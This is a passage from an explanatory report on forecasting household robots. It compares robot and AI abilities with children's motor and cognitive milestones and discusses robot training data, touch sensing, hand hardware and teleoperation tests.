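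Engineers can also make LEGO much easier for a robot by giving it a tool designed for the bricks. A large industrial arm with such a tool has learned to handle them with 100% success. A kindergartner uses the same hands to build with LEGO, hold a spoon and pull on a sock, so a robot that matched the child at LEGO by using a special tool would still have far less general skill.

### From first steps to buttons

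Movement milestones cover a wider range of skills. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a checklist of what at least three quarters of children can do by each age. The table lists some of the checklist's items beside robot results from 2026.

| Milestone | Age | Closest robot result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up small bits of food between thumb and finger | 1 year | Warehouse arms pick varied items with over 99% success, in a space designed for them |
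| Walks without holding on | 18 months | Humanoids walk outdoors, in one case for hours in snow |
| Twists doorknobs or lids | 2½ years | A humanoid unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but screwed one in in only 36% |
| Turns book pages one at a time | 2½ years | No known robot had done Holson's harder version, finding page 67 of a paperback while holding it, by the end of August |
| Pours water or serves food, with an adult watching | 4 years | Robots could water plants, but spilled water and wet the leaves |
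| Fastens some buttons | 5 years | Physical Intelligence's robots could fold a shirt only if a person had buttoned it first |

The table supports the remark that robots have "a toddler's motor skills" when it is applied to their hands, but not to their legs. A toddler could not walk for hours in the snow, as a robot can. The remark also overstates what any one robot can do, because the right-hand column describes several different machines. An ordinary five-year-old can do everything in the left-hand column, even in someone else's home.

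Psychologists have tests that are stricter than a checklist. In the Movement Assessment Battery for Children, for example, young children post coins through a slot, thread beads, catch a beanbag and balance on one leg. An examiner then compares their scores with those of other children the same age. Robot makers such as Figure and Physical Intelligence have reported results on household chores instead. A robot's score on the battery would be easy to interpret and hard to inflate by choosing convenient tasks, if its makers didn't train it on the test items.

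*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI models' thinking, using 1,547 children aged five to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models took six of the same multiple-choice tests as the children and did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. Two of them, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every mathematics question right. But every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, which means telling which of two shapes is a turned copy of another and which is its mirror image.

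These models are no longer the newest, and even the commercial ones could write only short answers, which may have held them back. On several tests, the smaller models' errors matched younger children's errors better than the larger models' did. But models and children often did well on different questions. The children were better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. They were also better at rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the models were better with solid ones.

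### Brooks's four ages

In CNET's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007), Brooks set four research goals, each tied to a different age: a two-year-old's ability to recognize objects, a four-year-old's understanding of language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He had already mentioned the goals for object recognition and dexterity in The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, where he also said that robots had become pretty good at navigation but that none manipulated their environment.

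His later essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* explains what he means by each. A two-year-old knows that an oddly shaped chair is a chair, and that a rock can serve as one. During a public talk, Brooks held up a key and asked a two-year-old in the audience what it was. She answered that it was a key, though she had never seen that particular key before.

A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, write legibly, eat with chopsticks, cut vegetables with a little instruction, dress a doll and safely pick up a cat. The child can usually judge by sight whether to lift an unfamiliar object with one hand, two hands, or by hugging it against the chest. The child's hand begins to take the right shape as it reaches for the object. Brooks wrote that no robot could do any of these things in the general case, meaning in a new place with objects it had not seen before.

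Progress on the four goals has been very uneven. Language models now far exceed a four-year-old at most tasks involving words, although Brooks also had in mind skills such as following a noisy conversation among several people. Vision-language models can name an unfamiliar key or an odd chair, but they have had more trouble with other things small children find easy. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that image generators, now about a year old, failed completely at tracing a path through a maze or connecting lines.

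Robots are furthest from meeting the dexterity goal. They have turned keys, folded clothes they hadn't seen before and washed a greasy pan, so Brooks's statement is no longer true of every task on his list. But a robot that can fold a new shirt in a new home is still far from matching the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can also do the rest of the list.

This goal is also the most useful of the four for forecasting household robots. Brooks thinks a robot that cares for elderly people will need about the manual skills of a six-year-old, but with the ability to handle adult weights. The same skills with an adult's strength would be enough for most housework. Parents stop six-year-olds from cooking alone more because of their poor judgement and attention than because of their manual skills. A robot could therefore come close to human-level physical interaction without anything like the ten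 more years of development that a child needs to grow up.

Brooks deliberately gives no test for these goals. He wants well-informed people to judge a machine after spending a lot of time with it and with children of the right age, because he has watched competitions, including those based on the Turing test, reward people for gaming the rules. His worry is reasonable, given the policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO while barely using their instructions. But without a test, two well-informed people could disagree for years about whether a robot had reached a goal.

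### What surprises a baby

Babies can't explain what they know about physics, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a baby sees a possible event and an impossible one that is otherwise the same. If babies look longer at the impossible one, and the experimenters have ruled out other reasons, the babies probably expected something else to happen.

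*Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs, Yuile and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to test ten neural-network designs for understanding video. Its benchmark, InfLevel, covers three principles: objects don't appear or vanish, solid objects don't pass through each other, and unsupported objects fall. *Is AI smarter than an infant?* (Weihs and Kembhavi) illustrates the third principle with a person who shows that a cup has no bottom and then drops a ball into it. If the ball stays in the cup, the video shows an impossible event. Babies reason correctly about many such events by four and a half months. Across 60 experiments, the networks did little or no better than chance.

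A model has no gaze to measure, so later researchers have mostly used its prediction error. The model predicts what comes next in the video, and the error $E$ is the distance between its prediction and what actually follows. The model gets a pair right if

$$E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}} > 0.$$

Guessing would be right half the time.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results by this measure for V-JEPA, a forerunner of the model that LeCun's group later used to control robot arms. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, an older benchmark, and did at least as well on its hidden test as adults recruited online. On InfLevel it scored only 62%. A version of the model did better than untrained networks on tests of whether hidden objects still exist, but not significantly better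 on gravity or solidity. The gravity and solidity tests require a model to retain information from earlier in the video, such as the missing bottom of the cup. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the low frame rate of the model's video.

So the same model looked better than an adult on one test designed for infants and worse than a baby on another. Such results are hard to interpret partly because the tests measure several things at once. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) points out that tests of hidden objects also require memory, and replaces them with pairs of images, taken a moment apart, that show a hand moving things on a table.

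A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the extra prediction error occurred at the place and time of the impossible event. They trained a V-JEPA model on video from cameras worn on young children's heads. Early in training, the model was right on 66 of 150 pairs by the usual measure, which is worse than guessing. In 19 of those 66, the extra error came from elsewhere in the scene, with none where the impossible event happened.

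The newest test requires both sight and sound. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, report that their own model averaged 65.5% on the test's simpler scenarios and that Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's latest models, averaged 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99%, depending on the scenario. Today's best models therefore still lack some basic physical understanding.

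It is less clear how much this holds robots back. All these tests involve watching, and a robot can do many tasks without passing them. DYNA built a robot that can fold napkins all day without needing to test whether it expected a ball to fall through a bottomless cup. Understanding support and solidity should matter more when something goes wrong in an unfamiliar kitchen, such as when a plate is about to slide off a pile. Nobody in this line of research has yet shown that a model's score on an infant test predicts how well a robot running that model will do chores.

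### How much practice walking takes

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, studies how children learn to move. Before her work, researchers mostly had infants walk in a straight line across a mat. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), she and her colleagues filmed infants playing freely. *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months spent an hour in a playroom with a parent or other carer. They moved for only about a third of the time, but the average infant took 2,368 steps, travelled 701 metres and fell 17 times in the hour.

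That is about one fall every 140 steps. Over six active hours a day, it comes to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. At that rate, an infant would take around 2.5 million steps in six months. Relative to how much they moved, new walkers also fell no more often than expert crawlers, which helps to explain why babies switch from crawling to walking.

A full-size humanoid couldn't learn this way, because a hundred falls a day would soon wreck it. A one-year-old is about 75 centimetres tall, so by the scaling argument in Brooks's essay, a 1.5-metre robot moving at the same speed carries about eight times the energy. Engineers therefore usually have robots learn to walk in simulation, where many copies can practise at once and a fall does no damage. In one hour, 4,000 simulated robots get as many hours of practice as an infant playing six hours a day gets in nearly two years. Simulators reproduce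 walking better than they reproduce fingers handling cloth, which helps to explain why robots are better at walking than at using their hands.

For manipulation, robots and young children have had similar amounts of experience. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day reaches 10,000 waking hours, the amount of robot data behind Physical Intelligence's π0, at about two years and three months. The 20,000 hours behind LingBot-VLA correspond to about four and a half years. LeCun makes a related comparison based on how much a child has seen. The comparison is rough, because a child spends many of those hours sitting, eating or being carried, while operators recorded the robots' hours specifically for training. Still, the best policies of the past two years were less dexterous than a preschooler, which suggests that hours of experience are not all that matters.

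The variety of practice seems to matter as well as the quantity. Cole and Adolph (2023), in *Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World*, point out that infants practise on a body that keeps changing. They can grow by half a centimetre to two centimetres in a day, and a bulky cloth nappy sets back a baby's walking by the equivalent of eight weeks' experience. Their movements vary too. Nearly three quarters of infants' bouts of walking follow a curved path, and they also step sideways and backwards. Cole and Adolph argue that infants therefore learn how to work out what they can do at each moment, rather than fixed facts about their bodies.

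This would be hard to test on children, because no experimenter can control how a baby walks all day. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) used simulated robots instead. They recorded the paths of infants at play and joined four minutes from each of 15 infants into an hour-long training course. One team of football-playing robots learned to walk on this course, while otherwise identical teams learned on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infant paths consistently won over 1,000 matches against each opponent. In a second tournament, the team trained on the most varied infant paths did best.

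Sudden turns help in football, so the contest favoured robots that had practised turning, but a robot in a kitchen also needs to turn and sidestep. The result agrees with Levine's view that a robot learns little from a million identical welds, and with the RoboTwin experiments, where training on varied simulated scenes made a real robot far better at cluttered tables. It also suggests that π0 lacked varied practice. Changing the arm's starting pose was enough to make it fail at LIBERO, and a baby has to cope with a comparable change after a growth spurt.

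### Lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec compared robots with animals rather than children, and used computing power to put dates on the comparison. In the late 1990s he started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. He estimated that it handles about a million points of an image ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

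$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions a second}.$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take around $10^{14}$ instructions a second, and that smaller brains would need proportionally fewer. He expected robots comparable to a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

He was about right on the hardware. He thought cheap machines would reach his figure for humans in the 2020s, and a high-end gaming graphics card sold in 2022 could do around 80 trillion ($8 \times 10^{13}$) arithmetic operations a second. An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of his instructions, but the match is close for a forecast made more than 20 years earlier.

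Machines have gained abilities in a different order from the one Moravec predicted as hardware improved. He expected lizard-level machines to do household chores from ready-made programs, mouse-level ones to learn from success and failure, monkey-level ones to rehearse actions in a model of the world, and human-level ones to reason. Reasoning came first. Language models could plan a dinner party before any robot could dependably clean a bathroom, a chore he placed at the lizard level. World-action models are beginning to predict the results of actions a few years before his date for monkey-level machines, while robots that learn on the job are behind his schedule and mostly practise one task at a time.

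This undermines Moravec's date of 2040 but doesn't show whether it is too early or too late. He got the date by estimating when computers would be powerful enough. By his own estimate they now seem to be, so the remaining obstacles are ones his calculation left out.

Brooks's animal dates are much later. In his 2018 predictions, he expected an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He didn't expect a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does within his lifetime, which he counted as lasting until 2050.

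These dates are little help in predicting when robots will do housework. Some robots can fold towels, but they have none of the attentiveness of a dog, which knows its owner and notices when something is wrong. A family might well buy a robot that does all its laundry years before anyone builds the doglike robot Brooks describes.

### Why a robot has no single age

A child's age indicates what the child can do because children's abilities develop together and in a fairly regular order. If a girl can button her coat, one can safely assume that she can also turn a page, carry a cup and find the bathroom. The same inference fails for robots. Physical Intelligence's robots managed most of Holson's first Olympic tasks, which would suit an eight-year-old, but one of the company's robots put utensils in the oven because it couldn't open a drawer.

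Training explains the difference. A child gets better at fastening buttons partly through years of handling other things, while a company can give a robot hundreds of demonstrations of one chore and none of similar ones. A robot's best task therefore mostly shows where its makers put their effort. Its performance on tasks they didn't choose is much better evidence of how well it would work in a home.

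Forecasters also can't predict robots' progress by extrapolating from children's ages. If robots had the dexterity of a one-year-old in 2020 and a three-year-old in 2026, they wouldn't necessarily have that of a six-year-old in 2035. Children's progress depends on their growing bodies and brains, while robots' progress depends on data, hardware and money. A software update can also give every robot of the same design a new skill overnight, whereas each child has to learn it from the beginning.

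Lists of what children can do are still useful because nobody wrote them with robots in mind. Suppose an examiner could pick any tasks from the CDC's items for five-year-olds and Brooks's list for six-year-olds, and a single robot, in a home it had never entered, succeeded nine times out of ten without special training. That would be stronger evidence for a date near 2030 than another polished video of a robot folding towels. If robots still can't do this by 2030, forecasts in the late 2030s or beyond will look much more plausible.

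## Whether data, touch or hands set the limit

Robots lack both the years of varied practice and the excellent hands that most children have by the age of six, and roboticists disagree about which they need more. If robots mainly lack data, the wait depends on how fast companies can collect it, which depends largely on money. If they lack touch or good enough hands, someone has to invent and manufacture the missing parts, and dates around 2030 look much less likely.

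### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has made the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would take on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train today's vision-language models. The largest robot data set he knew of held about one year of recordings, which a large team had collected in under a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to collect as much data as ChatGPT was trained on.

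Goldberg doesn't expect the rate to stay the same, and much of his essay is about how to raise it. His own forecast, in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), is that humanoids won't be working as surgeons or butlers in two years, five years "or even 10 years", which means 2035 at the earliest. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines use the mixture of learning and conventional engineering that he recommends.

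His essay doesn't show the arithmetic behind the 100,000 years. It cites a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. LeCun has published a similar sum, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies out. It assumes that a large language model trains on $10^{13}$ tokens, that a token is about three quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day:

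$$\frac{10^{13} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60 \times 8 \times 365} \approx 170{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

So Goldberg's figure is about right for a model of that size. But someone who read day and night would finish in a third of the time, about 57,000 years, and Goldberg doesn't specify whether his figure assumes nonstop reading.

If his years are continuous, 100,000 of them come to 876 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording for 20 hours a day, would collect that much in

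$$\frac{876{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000 \times 20 \times 365} = 12 \text{ years}.$$

A fleet of 100,000 robots would need just over one year.

Operators are a bigger obstacle than robots. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that eight hours of teleoperation produces only eight hours of data. The smaller fleet would need 25,000 eight-hour shifts every day. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the operators alone would cost about $17.5 billion over the 12 years. That is far more than the roughly $1 billion Figure plans to spend on data and computing in a year, but the largest technology companies could afford it if they were confident it would work.

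### How much robot data exists

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, lists 44 collections of recordings from real robots. Among those with a stated length, the longest is ABC-130K, with 3,591 hours covering 197 tasks, followed by AgiBot World Beta, with 2,976 hours covering 217 tasks. Companies may have much larger private collections.

| Data | Hours | How many times larger 876 million hours is |
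|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,591 | 244,000 |
| Robot data behind LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 | 44,000 |
| Ambi's package-sorting machines | About 193,000 (22 years) | 4,500 |

Public data sets have grown slowly in length. In 2015 the researchers Pinto and Gupta collected 700 hours of a robot trying to grasp things, and 11 years later the longest set in the survey is only about five times as long. But their robot had one task and didn't need a person to steer it. The newer sets cover hundreds of tasks, and some cover many kinds of robot. Open X-Embodiment, which has no stated length, contains 2.4 million recordings from 22 kinds.

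How soon robots could close the gap depends mostly on how fast the data grows. If the largest dataset were 20,000 hours in 2026 and doubled every year, it would reach 876 million hours in about 15 years, in the early 2040s. If it grew tenfold every year, it would reach that size in under five years, around 2031. These dates are close to the sceptics' and the optimists' forecasts respectively, so the 100,000-year figure can't be used to choose between them.

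Ambi's dataset is the largest in the table and also the narrowest. Goldberg says its machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. If both figures cover the same work, the machines sort about 520 packages an hour. They drop a package a few times an hour, which is about one in 170 if "a few" means three. That is good performance at one job, but a robot won't learn to make a bed from any amount of package-sorting data.

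### Whether reading time and robot time are comparable

LeCun measures experience in bytes instead of years, and gets a very different picture. In 2024 he wrote that in four years, "a child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs", as Scientific American reports. His sum assumes that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and that each eye sends signals along a million nerve fibres, at 10 bytes a second per fibre:

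$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}.$$

At two bytes a token, the text comes to $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. The child has received about 58 times as much data, a figure LeCun rounds down to 50.

He has since changed the numbers. In a 2026 talk described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take 400,000 years to read, and said a four-year-old has seen about the same amount of data. The factor of 50 has disappeared because he now counts both more text and less vision.

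The amount of data a child takes in through vision is very uncertain. LeCun's original calculation implies that the two optic nerves carry 160 megabits a second, while other estimates are between 1 and 10 megabits. At those lower rates, the child has taken in between a third and nearly four times as much data as the text in the 2024 calculation. His broader point, that children learn a great deal from watching the world, doesn't depend on this ratio.

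Robot datasets also look much larger when measured in bytes. If a robot's cameras produce one megabyte of compressed video a second, the 20,000 hours behind LingBot-VLA amount to $7.2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. That is more than three times the text in LeCun's 2024 calculation, although the same data is 44,000 times too small by Goldberg's measure.

Neither measure accounts for how much can be learned from each hour of data. In an hour, a person reads 15,000 words, mostly in sentences they haven't seen before, while DYNA's napkin-folding robot folds about 35 almost identical napkins. On that comparison, there is often less to learn from an hour of robot data than from an hour of reading, so the gap is even wider than Goldberg says.

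But a household robot needs to know much less than a chatbot. It doesn't need to learn law, chemistry or dozens of languages, and it can get general knowledge of kitchens from a model already trained on the web. The 100,000-year figure is also based on the data used to train the largest language models, and a model can be useful with less.

Children are the best evidence that learning physical tasks doesn't require 876 million hours of data. The four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake for 16,000 hours, about 1/55,000 of that, and can already pour water and put on a coat. The child has advantages that no robot has, including a brain shaped by evolution and a sense of touch. Goldberg's estimate is therefore best read as the amount of data needed to train a robot the way companies trained chatbots, using only recordings of robots. Better learning methods or other kinds of data would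 narrow the gap.

### What can replace robot recordings

Ye and colleagues arrange the available kinds of data in a pyramid. Recordings from real robots are at the top because a robot can use them directly, but they are the most expensive. The data in each lower layer is generally easier to collect but further from what a robot needs.

| Kind of data | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
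| Real robots | Movements the robot can carry out, and their results | A low cost, since most recordings need a robot, an operator and somebody to reset the scene |
| Handheld grippers | A gripper's movements in ordinary places, with no robot present | The positions of a robot's joints |
| Video of people | Skilled hands, real physics and everyday variety | Robot movements, which software has to reconstruct |
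| Simulation | Robot movements and exact labels, at almost no cost per hour | Accurate physics |
| Text and images from the web | General knowledge of objects and rooms | Any record of contact or its results |

A handheld gripper looks like the end of a robot arm with a handle on it. A person picks things up with it in a kitchen while it records its own motion. This avoids the cost of a robot and lets people collect data in many more homes. Software then has to work out how a particular arm could make the same movements. The person can also do only what the gripper allows, so a robot can't learn to use fingers from this data.

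Video is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of which shows people cooking or folding laundry. But video is two-dimensional, and he doesn't expect researchers to recover the precise motion of fingers and objects from it in the foreseeable future.

Figure's results suggest that recordings of people are still useful, since its robots succeeded six times as often in unfamiliar homes when their training included such recordings. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goldberg, who is worried about precision, because Figure's tasks were tidying, folding towels and making beds. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guesses that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to about one to three centimetres, which is good enough for a towel but not for a button.

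Companies can also collect video much faster than robot recordings. People uploaded 16 million clips to Figure in four months. If each clip lasts a minute, they total about 270,000 hours, or 30 years.

Goldberg accepts that simulation works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but he calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Whether a grip holds depends on friction, tiny irregularities in a surface and how materials bend, all of which are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

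Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at MIT, agrees that robots won't get enough data from the real world but thinks simulation is the solution. In OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025), he says robot models "are not going to work just the way they are being trained today". He has since co-founded Eka Robotics, whose robots learn to grip by trial and error in a physics simulator and then use the skill on real hardware. The company claims its robots pick 1,500 objects an hour, compared with about 600 for a person (Dina, *Eka Robotics raises $150M for robots that grip by feel*, 2026).

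If that figure is right, simulation can work very well for at least one kind of manipulation. But picking up objects is much simpler than handling cloth or food, and the figure measures speed, not how often the robots drop things. Eka also says it can generate thousands of hours of experience in minutes. At an assumed 1,000 hours a minute, it would produce Goldberg's 876 million hours in about 20 months. So simulation is limited by how closely simulated contact matches real contact, not by the amount of data.

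### How much more data would help

Several experiments show that robots improve with more or better data, but it is hard to make a forecast from these results. RoboTwin's experiment with simulated demonstrations and Figure's with recordings of people each compare only two points and add a different kind of data, so neither shows how much the next doubling of the data would help.

A simple model shows why this matters. In many areas of machine learning, errors fall roughly as a power of the amount of data. If a robot's failure rate $f$ behaves this way, then for an amount of data $D$ and some constants $k$ and $\alpha$,

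$$f = k D^{-\alpha}.$$

Figure's robots failed in 44% of trials, and the Manifold bet allows failure on 5% of chores. To close that gap, a company would need to multiply its data by $(44/5)^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures how quickly failures fall as data grows. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, that is about 77 times as much data, which a rich company could collect in a few years. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, it is about 6,000 times as much. A forecaster who expects capable household robots by 2030 from more data alone is in effect assuming that $\alpha$ is fairly high.

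The kind of data matters too. Ye and colleagues warn that adding repetitive recordings may help very little. They think new robot data is becoming valuable mainly when it covers neglected kinds of contact or has more detailed labels. They also say that current data sets rarely include failures and recoveries. Robots need examples of both to learn to correct their own mistakes in a home.

Goldberg wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, such as software that calculates a collision-free path for the arm, instead of waiting for enough data. Robots could then become reliable enough to sell and collect data as they work. This has succeeded at Ambi, and he believes it has at Waymo. But the RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, points out that earlier hand-engineered methods solved specific problems and couldn't cope with the variety of unstructured places.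 His approach therefore looks like a better route to useful warehouse robots than to a household robot. In January 2026 he still gave the shortage of data as the main reason that robots have had nothing like the sudden progress of chatbots (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*).

### What people feel with their fingertips

Even a vast amount of video would leave out what a hand feels. Brooks describes the sense of touch using decades of work by Roland Johansson at Umeå University and David Ginty at Harvard. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they stop responding to steady pressure and in how large an area of skin they cover.

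The nerve endings detect different things. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and let a person make out shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the faint vibrations of an object that has begun to slip, so the person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect vibrations from further away, and Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

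In Johansson's match experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, the same task took her about 28 seconds. She failed many times to pick up a match, couldn't lift one that had fallen on the table, and had to straighten the matches in the box before she could grasp one. She then fumbled as she turned it round.

Brooks uses this as evidence that robots need a better sense of touch than anyone has built. It is only one person doing one task, and she had no time to get used to being numb. But it also supports a more optimistic reading, because she succeeded in four times the normal time, and the Manifold bet allows a robot five times as long as a person. She could also still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, which makes her roughly comparable to a robot with force sensors in its joints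 and no sensitive skin. Such a robot might manage many delicate tasks slowly, if its policy were as good as her brain.

Robot engineers make the same distinction between touch and force. Ye and colleagues explain that a tactile sensor on a fingertip measures where contact occurs, how the pressure is spread and whether the object is starting to slip. A force sensor in the wrist or a joint measures only the total push or twist. A force sensor can usually detect that a plug has hit the edge of a socket, but it gives much less information about a slipping egg.

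In 2025 Brooks wrote that people had no established way to record touch and replay it. Recording touch is now becoming more common for robots. In the survey, only two of the 30 data sets from before 2026 include tactile data, compared with seven of the 14 from 2026. Two of those seven, RoboMIND 2.0 and Baihu-VTouch, have more than 1,000 hours of data each. But robot sensors measure touch much more crudely than people feel it, and different robots have different sensors. Ye and colleagues still put large tactile data sets first in their list of open problems.

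### Whether touch makes robots better

Researchers can measure how much touch helps by training two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations, one with tactile data and one without, and comparing their success rates. Eka's figures compare its robots with people, so they don't show how much touch helps. A robot that picks 1,500 objects an hour might be fast because of its force sensing, its training or its motors.

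Agrawal argues that force is essential at the moment of contact. "Vision tells you roughly where the object is", he told TechCrunch, as quoted by Dina, and force supplies the remaining information. Eka's hand detects when its grip is slipping and corrects it. This may also explain why simulation works for Eka when Goldberg expects it to fail. A robot that can sense its errors doesn't need a perfectly accurate simulator, because it can adjust when real friction differs from the simulation. If so, better touch would also reduce the need for real-world data.

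Physical Intelligence's robots, however, relied on cameras and still succeeded with the key and the peanut butter, so touch isn't strictly necessary for these tasks. It could still make a robot more dependable at them, since the company's robots failed about half the time across the whole set of tasks.

Ordinary success rates can also fail to reflect the value of touch. A robot that puts every tomato in the bowl would score 100% even if it bruised half of them. SoftVTBench, a data set and benchmark for soft objects, measures how much an object slips and how hard the robot squeezes it, even when the robot completes the task.

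### Strong, cheap and durable hands

A hand with jointed fingers needs many small motors that are strong, light and able to survive constant use. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had managed this well enough for real industrial work. According to Dina, Eka designed its own hand with more force sensors than a standard gripper has. Eka reports that the hardware costs less than $1,000 and should last for 5 million cycles. The company's goal is 20 million, the level of standard industrial arms.

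How long the hand lasts depends on where it works. If picking up an object takes one cycle, a robot that picks 1,500 objects an hour for 20 hours a day would use up the present hand's 5 million cycles in about five and a half months. A hand that lasted 20 million cycles would work for nearly two years. A household robot might grasp things 1,000 times a day, and at that rate even the present hand would last almost 14 years. Cycle counts leave out the water, grease and knocks of a home, but durability still seems a more serious problem for factories than for homes. A replacement hand would also cost under $1,000, a small part of the price of a $20,000 robot.

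A robot with a capable hand can still fail at a task. The Apollo robot used the same kind of hand to screw in a light bulb and to unscrew one, but it was far better at unscrewing. Its fingers could evidently hold and turn a bulb, so its main difficulty was probably lining the bulb up with the socket, which depends on sensing and control. In the interview that The Robot Report republished in September 2025, Goldberg said no robot could change a light bulb, so even a 36% success rate at screwing one in is progress.

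Investors are funding work on both touch and hands. Eka raised $150 million in October 2026, and in the same week the Zurich company Enact raised $30 million to give robots a sense of touch. In May, the Chinese robot-hand maker Linkerbot was seeking a $6 billion valuation. This money should bring better hands sooner, but it isn't evidence that the hands work.

### Letting a person control the robot

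A simple way to separate the possible limits is to have a skilled person control the robot remotely, using its own cameras and hands, and see whether they can do the task. If they can, the hardware is good enough and the policy needs to improve. Teleoperators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so their success also shows that the task is possible with vision and human judgement.

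The tasks that robots have already tried give fairly clear results:

| Task | With a person in control | With a policy in control | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo's 18 real-world tasks | No failures | 12.8% success for the best policy | Policy |
| Turning a sock inside out | 176 successful recordings | Has succeeded, but not dependably | Policy |
| Reaching inside a shirt sleeve | Gripper too wide | Not done | Hand |
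| Peeling an orange without a tool | Gripper unable to do it | Not done | Hand |

RoboDojo provides the strongest evidence. People using the same kind of arms never failed, so nearly all of the gap between 12.8% and 100% must come from the policies. But the result is biased because people who design benchmarks choose tasks their robots can physically do. Hardware isn't the limit on those 18 tasks, but the result can't show what share of all household tasks the same arms could manage.

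Companies' deployments provide similar evidence. Ultra has a remote team that takes over when its packing robot gets stuck, and each time the team solves the problem, it shows that the robot's body was capable of the job. If a person was steering 1X's Neo when it watered plants, as Rivière and Denain suspect, the video is still decent evidence that the hardware can water plants, though poor evidence of autonomy.

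A failed test is harder to interpret, because the controls may have caused the failure. Holson, as quoted by Brooks, says that operators get no force feedback at the wrists, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and have no sense of touch. Ye and colleagues say that virtual reality controllers and joysticks can introduce delays and reduce precision. RoboDojo's experts succeeded in only 64% of the simulated precision tasks, but the virtual reality setup may have limited them more than the arms did.

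Better controls would make the test fairer. Ye and colleagues describe a newer arrangement in which the operator holds the robot arm by a handle and feels when it meets resistance. Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, and the wearer feels resistance in the finger joints. If someone wearing it could button a shirt, the robot hand would be good enough for buttons, and the recordings would be good training data.

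For folding, tidying and similar chores, the main limit in 2026 is the policy. Better training could improve robots that already exist, which favours the forecasts of earlier dates for those chores. Harder tasks, such as fastening buttons or finding keys at the bottom of a bag, may also need better hands and touch. Operators could test this by trying the tasks on Brooks's list for a six-year-old, using the best robot hands on sale. If they can't do a task even with good force feedback, it probably needs new hardware, and more data alone is unlikely to help.

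## Whether general-purpose AI will speed up robotics

For folding, tidying and similar chores, robot bodies are already better than the policies that control them. General-purpose AI could improve those policies if a language model controlled the robot itself, or if AI systems took over robotics research. If either works well, forecasts for robots depend largely on forecasts for AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to beat top professionals at mainly non-physical work in 2050. If so, AI systems doing research would do little for robots in the 2030s. Someone who expects such AI by 2030 has good reason to expect capable robots soon afterwards.

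### A disagreement about bodies and brains

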